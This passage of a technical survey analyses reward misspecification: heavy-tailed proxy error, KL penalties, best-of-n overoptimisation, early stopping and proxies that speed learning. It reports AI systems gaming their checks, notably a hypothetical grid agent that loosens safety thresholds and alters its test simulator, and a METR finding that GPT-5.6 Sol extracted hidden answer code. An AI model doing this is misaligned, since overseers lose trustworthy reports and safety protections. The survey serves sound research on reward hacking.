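The proxy is P = R + X, where R is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while the Pareto and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an agent that takes a random option among those whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t. Raising t has much the same effect as raising n. They assume that R has a finite average and is independent of X, and prove two results:

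- If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and the tail of R is sufficiently thinner, the average true reward returns to the base average as t rises.
- If the tail of X is thinner than every exponential and R has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without bound.

The difference arises because the most likely explanation of a high score depends on the distributions of R and X. Suppose P = 10. If R and X are both standard normal, R = X = 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as R = 0 and X = 10, so a high score is strong evidence of a high true reward. If both instead have densities proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴), R = 0 and X = 10 is about 40 times as likely as R = X = 5. A very high score then usually means that one of the two is very large, and if the error has the heavier tail, it is almost always the error.

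Kwa and colleagues call the return to the base average "catastrophic Goodhart", but f only falls to 0 here. Independent error cannot push best-of-n below the base policy, because among answers with the same error, those with higher true reward are more likely to be chosen. In the example with a hundred options, f was negative because the worst option had the large error.

Gui and colleagues find that when the true reward has an upper limit and the error is independent, the effect of taking more draws depends on the error's tails. With normal error, the average true reward rises towards the limit. With Laplace error, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed error, it eventually returns to the base average. They simulated this with up to 512 draws, using Student's t distributions, which have thinner tails the more degrees of freedom they have. With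 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward peaked and then fell at all six correlations they tried, though it fell less when the correlation was higher. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

### Why a small KL divergence gives no protection

Engineers often penalise a language model for its KL divergence from the base policy, hoping that a model close to the base policy cannot exploit errors in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily small.

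Their construction takes the answers that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. These answers contribute at least c to the average proxy reward, since each scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(P>t)}$$

As t rises, the factor c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows, but more slowly than t if the tail is heavy, so the product goes to zero. The table below compares a heavy tail, where Pr(P > t) = t⁻³, with an exponential tail, where Pr(P > t) = e⁻ᵗ, for c = 10.

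| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the base policy 99.99 per cent of the time, so its true reward hardly changes if R is light-tailed, but its average proxy reward still rises by about 10 or more. Best-of-n with a small n cannot produce this policy, because it would have to make some answers 100 billion times as likely as they are under the base policy. A cap on chi-squared divergence would also rule it out. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist. They think training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the divergence.

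They also tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the small model's scores for 30,000 random strings. An outlier made Starling's scores for random strings harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one with a score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. Returning this string 1 per cent of the time would raise a policy's average proxy reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

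The tests suggest that these models' errors are light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. The tests don't show that the errors are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are.

### When the error depends on the true reward

Light-tailed error can still erase the gain in true reward if the error depends on R. In a counterexample from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, R is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when R lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of R and exactly right for the best options. But as the threshold rises, the average true reward goes back to zero. A score of 10 requires either an option worth 10 or a mediocre option with an error of about 10, and the second is far more likely because the error has twice the spread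 of R.

Best-of-n can also do worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normally distributed and its spread is largest at one level of true reward, best-of-n converges on options at that level. If that level is the lowest, the operator ends up with the worst options. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked pairs of options correctly 83 per cent of the time.

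For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The two maxima draw level at roughly

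$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. Misjudging the spread slightly can therefore change the safe number of samples several hundredfold. The formula is also an approximation for large n, and it gives the point where wrong answers catch up, which may not be where accuracy peaks.

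### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes under this kind of selection. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and called it the gold model. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then used each proxy for best-of-n and recorded the gold score of the winners. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

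$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers. The gain would not return to zero until 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers. The normal model predicts that the gain is almost linear in d, so β measures how far the results depart from that prediction. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after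 it stops helping.

Finding f also requires the gain from choosing by gold score. If gold scores are roughly normal, that gain is nearly proportional to d, so f is nearly proportional to α − βd. In that case f declines from the start, as it did with the hundred options, and falls to half its initial value by the time the gold score peaks.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. For normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, they prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, can gain no more than

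$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data part of this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well.

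An operator can avoid a decline by stopping at the right n or by using soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but favours those with higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 answers, with a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top 5 per cent of scores, where they reversed the relation. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best setting achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Finding that setting requires a sample of answers with known true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues call any decline after the peak "reward hacking", even if the result is still better than the base policy.

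It is less clear how often the decline happens in practice. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models could read both the question and the answer, accuracy did not fall by a statistically reliable amount with any of them. When one of them, Tulu, could read only the answer, accuracy peaked when it chose from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256. In a second dataset, with several subjects and many reward models, falls were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, that dataset has only 32 answers per prompt, so it provides little evidence about faults confined to the top 1 per cent of scores.

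## How the gain shrinks or reverses as the limits are loosened

In best-of-n sampling, an operator loosens the selection limit by drawing more answers. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes its own behaviour, and a looser size limit lets it move further from the base policy. It can't keep moving in the same direction forever, because a probability can't fall below zero and a day has a fixed number of hours. Karwowski and colleagues show how true reward that has been rising can start to fall when the agent reaches such a boundary.

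### Policies as points in a polytope

They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. This sum is a dot product, so every reward function has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest, as in the linear model.

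The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, such as a triangle or a cube. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For any reward function, at least one corner is optimal.

Suppose an agent starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises P fastest. It first travels in a straight line along P, and R rises along this whole stretch if the angle between P and R is less than 90 degrees. When the agent reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that side. The new direction may be more than 90 degrees from R, in which case R begins to fall. The agent may turn many times before it reaches the best corner for P, and R could start to fall at any turn. Later turns are riskier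 because each one leaves the path less aligned with P, so P rises more slowly.

The pupil's spare time gives a two-dimensional example. There is one state and three actions: resting, studying and practising test tricks. The shares of time spent on them sum to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. Suppose the pupil would gain 4 exam points by spending all the time on study and 5 by spending it all on tricks. Knowledge, R, is the share of time spent on study. The base policy is 60 per cent rest, 20 per cent study and 20 per cent tricks.

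Since the shares must sum to 1, only differences from the average reward matter. The average of 0, 4 and 5 is 3, so P rises fastest in the direction (−3, 1, 2), which moves time from rest, one third of it to study and two thirds to tricks. The angle between the two rewards is 71 degrees (cosine 0.33). In the table below, the limit is on the straight-line distance between the new shares and the old ones.

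| Distance limit | Rest, study, tricks when optimising P | Exam points | R when optimising P | R when optimising R | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 0, 0, 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

At a distance of 0.75 the pupil has no rest left to give up, so they can gain more points only by replacing study with tricks. In gaining the last 0.4 exam points, they lose all their knowledge, including what they had under the base policy.

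### Stopping early

A designer who could see the true reward would stop optimising the proxy when the true reward peaked. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows only that the angle between P and R is at most θ.

Let φ be the angle between the agent's current direction and P. For each unit of distance, the proxy rises by |P| cos φ, where |P| is the length of the proxy's direction vector. A true reward at an angle θ from P could be as far as φ + θ from the current direction, so it could fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. That happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The designer should therefore stop when

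$$\frac{\text{increase in } P}{\text{distance moved}} < |P|\sin\theta$$

The pupil's score rises by 3.74 points per unit of distance until the rest runs out, and by 0.71 after that. With θ at 71 degrees, the rule stops the pupil once the rate falls below 3.54. This happens when the rest runs out, with knowledge at 0.4, which is exactly the right place to stop. The designer could safely let the pupil continue only if θ were below about 11 degrees.

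The rule guards against a fall in any true reward within θ of the proxy, so it stops too early for most of them, which would have kept rising. Suppose the "tricks" are past papers, and the school decides that it wanted fluency with exam questions all along. Stopping when the rest runs out leaves that fluency at 0.6 when it could have reached 1, so the school loses half the possible gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and another reward at random, and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Early stopping prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size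 and type of world. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The 19.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, because people don't choose proxies by blending random rewards. It also includes cases where the true reward fell from its peak but stayed above its starting level, so f was still positive.

### Proxies that never rank policies the wrong way round

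*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al.) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and no increase in one can lower the other, so a proxy that was unhackable with respect to the true reward would never need early stopping.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen is harmless here because it is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

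This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the bedroom with probability 0.9. Its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true reward is 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy to 1 and lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

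If P and R point in different directions, an agent inside the polytope can take some small step that raises P and lowers R. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't rule out such a step. A finite list of policies can, because the step may lead to a policy that isn't on the list. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite list with at least two distinct occupancy measures has some useful unhackable proxy.

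This standard is very strict, as they acknowledge. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue that policy. The fraction captured, f, depends only on the agent's starting and final policies. The pupil's exam is hackable, yet f is 0.33 for every limit in the table up to 0.75. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible change of policy, but an agent can still gain true reward by optimising a hackable proxy.

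### Leaving out something valuable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that leave out something valuable, under the following assumptions:

- The state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value.
- The true reward rises with every attribute, while the proxy rises with some of them and ignores the rest.
- Raising any attribute uses up a shared resource, and the total is capped.
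- The rewards and the cost change continuously, and the agent can adjust each attribute separately.

They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest value there. Suppose one omitted attribute were above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

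In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example where x is happiness and y is beauty. The true reward is x + y, the proxy is x, and the resource cap is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither attribute can fall below 0. The best state is x = y = 3.32, with a true reward of 6.64. An agent that optimises the proxy ends with x = 4.25 and y = 0. The next table shows the result from two starting points and adds a version in which beauty can fall to −10.

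| Start (x, y) | Lowest possible y | R at the start | R after optimising P | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 | −2.7 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.09 |
| 3, 3 | −10 | 6 | −5.68 | −18 |
| 2, 2 | −10 | 4 | −5.68 | −3.7 |

When beauty can fall to −10, the agent gives up ten more units of it to gain only 0.07 units of happiness. The proxy doesn't include beauty, so even this bad trade increases the proxy.

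### When does omission cause a loss?

The theorem determines where the omitted attributes end up, but the true reward can still rise, as the second row shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, which Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true reward, the set of states that reach it within the resource cap, ignoring the attributes' minimum values, must be closed and bounded, so that no attribute can rise or fall indefinitely within the set. Under this condition, the agent can push the true reward down to any given level if the minimum for some omitted attribute is low enough.

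Neth has two objections. The first is that minimum values in the real world may not be low enough. The example satisfies Compactness, but an agent that starts at (2, 2) with a minimum of 0 still ends up slightly better off. The second is that Compactness excludes every true reward with a worst possible value. If we map x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, an agent that starts at (3, 3) makes the same harmful choice, but Compactness no longer holds.

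He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true reward, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the start.

If optimising the true reward would improve on the start, Minimal Balance implies that f is below 1, because the proxy's final state can't be the best one. Actual Balance implies that f is below 0. The start at (3, 3) with a minimum of 0 satisfies both conditions, but the start at (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance.

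Neth's objections are correct if the aim is to predict whether a particular proxy will do harm. Compactness concerns a different question, how bad the loss could get if the minimum values were lower, and the last two rows of the table show that this matters too. Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that the omitted attributes fall to their minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that this would be worse than the start. But a designer can at least try to check it, by asking whether any amount of what the proxy measures could make up for having as little as possible of what it leaves out. A university department that counts publications might well decide that no number of trivial papers would be enough.

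Both arguments still depend on the attributes competing for a resource and on the agent being able to change them separately. A bakery that counts only loaves sold can't let the taste of its bread fall to the minimum, because customers would stop buying it. The model excludes such cases because none of its attributes affects another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe how a designer can avoid the loss by repeatedly updating the proxy to include the attributes that add the most and the least true reward per unit of resource, while holding the other attributes fixed. Neth replies that a designer who could measure these contributions would hardly need a proxy.

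### Very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before it is safe to give to a very capable agent. Their agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy that scores highest on the proxy. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about.

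Marklund and colleagues compare two robots that know nothing about the true reward. One has an untrained neural network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is highly capable and optimises an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world into something people would find worthless. They call a result catastrophic if its average true reward is below a threshold V, which they set between the average true rewards of these two cases.

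To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{a}\left(V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here ε is the average true reward from optimising the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Because the agent may not be able to reach a given good outcome, the designer has to describe roughly 1/a alternatives.

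With invented values of V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits (half a gigabyte) of information about what the designer wants. With less, the agent does worse than the untrained robot, so f is negative if the untrained robot is the base policy.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid these changes if they thought of them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

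The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. Human preferences clearly don't work this way, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same true reward, and a becomes the attainability of a whole group. A broad group, such as "the power stays on and nobody has altered the safety systems", might be attainable in almost every environment. The value of a would then be close to 1, and the bound would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4.

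Marklund and colleagues expect a to stay tiny, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments. The theorem therefore shows that a safe proxy needs an enormous amount of information if good outcomes are hard to reach and hard to generalise about, but it doesn't show that the outcomes people want are like this.

### Why a weaker agent can do better

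Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximises λP minus its KL divergence from a base policy that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, so a smaller λ keeps the agent closer to the base. For any positive amount of information, some proxy with no more than that amount lets the agent do better than the base at some λ. This requires only that the policies in the base sometimes differ in true reward.

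When λ is small, the weight on each policy is almost linear in P, as it is under a cap on chi-squared divergence, so the true reward rises if r is positive. As λ grows, the agent concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy reward, where the original correlation may no longer hold.

The pupil's exam follows this pattern. Suppose the pupil starts by dividing time equally among rest, study and tricks, which are still worth 0, 4 and 5 points. Under the KL penalty, each activity's share of time is proportional to e^(λ × points), where "points" is what that activity is worth.

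| λ | Share of time on study |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.28 | 38% |
| 0.66 | 33% |
| 2 | 12% |

The best λ adds only about 4 percentage points of study, and any λ above 0.66 leaves the pupil with less knowledge than at the start. Under Goldilocks' Law, a good λ exists for some proxy, but the law doesn't give a way to find it or to predict how large the gain will be.

### Tests with more capable agents

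In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of what happens as agents become more capable. They trained agents on nine proxies in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For five of the nine proxies, the agents ended up with low true reward. For four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly once the neural network passed a certain size.

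In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation. With smaller networks, the self-driving car merged onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Only larger networks learned to block the ramp.

Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In a traffic task, more precise control of the car lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the drop.

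Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of each agent, first when training was less than 1 per cent complete and again when the proxy reward peaked. The correlation was usually lower the second time, but in most cases it was still strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. Among the examples they tested, it was negative only for the merging task with average speed as the proxy. A positive correlation early in training therefore didn't prevent a later loss of true reward. This fits the polytope account, in which a positive correlation ensures a gain only until the agent has to turn.

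More capability didn't always lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. These experiments compare agents of different sizes and don't give a value for f. The networks were also small by current standards, so the results are better evidence that such reversals can happen than of how often they happen now.

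Sudden drops in true reward are hard to catch without observing it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted agent. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

More recently, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, evaluated OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a "50 per cent time horizon", which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other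 public model it had tested with the same basic software.

When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, which is its usual practice, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

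The difference is between getting a high score and completing the task as intended. It doesn't measure f, because all three estimates come from the same model's attempts under different scoring rules. To calculate f, METR would also have needed results from a base policy and from a model optimised for completing the tasks properly under the same limits.

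## When optimising a proxy yields more true reward than optimising the true reward

An agent with limited abilities sometimes gets more true reward by optimising a proxy than by optimising the true reward itself, though greater capability can make a useful proxy harmful. A beginner at chess who thinks only about checkmate will have little to guide them in most positions, because the end of the game is too far away to calculate. They will probably win more games by trying to capture more pieces than they lose. A player who could calculate every game to its end would gain nothing from counting pieces.

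As with the tomato-watering robot, the fraction captured, f, can exceed 1 only if the agent falls short of the maximum when it optimises R. It may have too little data, train for too short a time or plan too few steps ahead. Optimising a proxy can then yield more true reward if the proxy is easier to learn from.

### Imitating successful attempts

A simple case is success conditioning, the training method that Russo analyses, in which the agent imitates the actions in its successful attempts. Suppose the base policy takes action a with probability p_a, action a leads to success with probability q_a, and the average success rate is q̄. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of action a is

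$$p_a\,\frac{q_a}{\bar q}$$

An action with a success rate 10 per cent above average therefore becomes 10 per cent more likely. If all actions succeed about equally often, the policy hardly changes, no matter how many attempts the agent has made.

Russo measures this with the action-influence, which is the square of the standard deviation of the success rates divided by their average:

$$I = \left(\frac{\sigma_q}{\bar q}\right)^2$$

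He proves that, in every situation, the action-influence equals the chi-squared divergence between the new and old choices of action. He also proves that it equals the relative gain from changing that one choice, so an action-influence of 0.01 means that the change raises the success rate by 1 per cent of its old value.

Now suppose the agent imitates attempts that succeed by a proxy. An action's advantage is its success rate minus the average, and r here is the correlation between the true and proxy advantages across the base policy's actions. The gain in true reward from imitating proxy successes is rσ_Rσ_P/P̄, where the bar again marks an average. The gain from imitating true successes is σ_R²/R̄. Dividing the first by the second gives Russo's result:

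$$\frac{\text{gain from proxy successes}}{\text{gain from true successes}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{I_P}{I_R}}$$

The proxy wins if its action-influence is large enough to make up for an imperfect correlation.

For example, a pupil tries four study plans equally often. The true reward is whether the pupil can solve an unfamiliar problem at the end of the week, and the proxy is whether they get top marks in a quiz.

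| Plan | Solves the problem | Gets top marks | Share after imitating solved problems | Share after imitating top marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.260 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.220 | 0.175 |

The quiz puts the two best plans in the wrong order, and r is 0.8. The rates of solving the problem and of getting top marks both have a standard deviation of 0.045, but the pupil solves the problem half the time and gets top marks only a fifth of the time. The action-influence is therefore 0.008 for the problem and 0.05 for the quiz. The formula gives 0.8 × √(0.05/0.008) = 2, so imitating top marks should gain twice as much true reward as imitating solved problems. The actual gains match this, since imitating top marks raises the chance of solving the problem from 0.5 to 0.508, while imitating solved problems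 raises it to 0.504.

This counts as f = 2 if the limit is one round of imitation. But the proxy's advantage comes entirely from taking a larger step, because imitating top marks moved the pupil further from their old habits, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.05 instead of 0.008. If the pupil optimised the true reward directly with a divergence of 0.05, the gain would be 0.01 and f would be 0.8, which equals r, as it should when both rewards are optimised under the same cap on divergence.

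The proxy's advantage also disappears with repetition. Suppose the pupil repeats the process, each time starting from the new mixture of plans, with enough attempts to estimate every rate exactly. After five rounds, imitating top marks has gained 0.025 and imitating solved problems has gained 0.019. By the eighth round, imitating top marks has gained less than imitating solved problems. In the end, a pupil who imitates top marks always uses plan B and solves the problem 52 per cent of the time, while one who imitates solved problems always uses plan A and solves it 56 per cent of the time, which makes f a third.

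### Raising the bar for success

Many tasks have a graded result instead of success or failure. To apply success conditioning without changing the goal, Russo treats a result between 0 and 1 as a probability, so a result of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of counting as a success. Engineers more often set a threshold and train the agent to imitate every attempt that scores above it. The threshold is a proxy because it counts a result just above it the same as a perfect one.

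Russo's example has 100 options, which the base policy chooses equally often. One special option has an average result of 0.9, and its results are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their results are mostly near 0 or near 1. Russo gives these ordinary options slightly different spreads. The figures below were calculated for this section using the middle of his range for all 99.

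| What counts as a success | Success rate, special option | Success rate, ordinary options | New chance of choosing the special option | Change in average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result treated as a probability | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8% | +0.0031 |
| Result above 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 3.0% | +0.0082 |
| Result above 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.7% | +0.0028 |
| Result above 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.2% | −0.0030 |

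With a threshold of 0.8, the agent gains 2.6 times as much true reward as with the faithful method, because the special option nearly always passes and the others mostly fail. At 0.99, the special option almost never passes, and the agent learns to imitate gambles that happened to pay off.

Russo finds the same pattern with his varied options. Moderately high thresholds do much better than the faithful method, and extreme ones lower the true reward. Imitating true successes exactly can never lower the average true reward, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a proxy. His results also leave out the effects of limited data. In the quiz example, 1,000 weeks would give the pupil about 500 solved problems to imitate but only 200 top marks, and a stricter threshold would leave fewer.

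### How a mediocre answer can stall learning

Language models usually learn from rewards by policy gradient, a method that changes the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which answers become more likely along the way. In their simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The score grows at the rate

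$$\text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

The score of a common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore grow faster than that of a rare answer that is much better. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the model starts by giving the best answer 1 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 92 per cent and the others 7 per cent, the average reward is 0.676. The best answer's score then grows at 0.01 × 0.324 = 0.003, and the mediocre answer's at 0.92 × 0.124 = 0.114, which is 35 times as fast. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the best answer becomes even rarer.

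Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The mediocre answer is then no better than average, and the best answer is too rare for its probability to grow quickly, so learning almost stops.

Now suppose a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average proxy reward starts at −0.98 and only the best answer is above it, so the model moves straight towards that answer. If training ends when the proxy-trained model has nearly reached the best answer and the model trained on the true reward is still stuck near 0.8, f is about (1 − 0.676)/(0.8 − 0.676) = 2.6.

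Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero. In this simple setting, the best answer is the same under both rewards, so the proxy changes only the speed of learning, and f returns to 1 with unlimited training. The proxy also works only if the model sometimes produces the best answer during training. Otherwise, every answer it gives would get −1 and it would learn nothing, whereas the true reward would at least teach it to give the mediocre answer.

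The result also depends on how similar the mediocre and best answers are. If they share features, as an unfinished proof and a finished one might, learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely. When they are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre answer may be necessary for reaching the best one. If their features conflict, the stall lasts longer and can be permanent.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

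Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort errors in a proxy by their effect on learning. Giving too little reward to a common, mediocre answer can help, for the reason above. Giving a moderate reward to a common but bad answer is harmful even if the best answer still has the highest proxy reward, because the model can get stuck on the bad one. The most familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest reward.

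Other errors are benign, meaning they make little difference. If an answer's proxy reward is below the initial average, its exact value usually doesn't matter, because the average proxy reward never falls during training, so the answer stays below it and loses probability. The exception is the best answer, which the model needs to learn. Errors about very rare answers are benign too, because an answer's effect on training is proportional to its probability.

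However, the guarantee for rare answers covers only short periods of training. Longer training requires the answers to be rarer, and in the simple model each extra unit of training time lowers their permitted probability by a factor of about 22,000. The proof also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, where a rare answer can have an enormous proxy reward.

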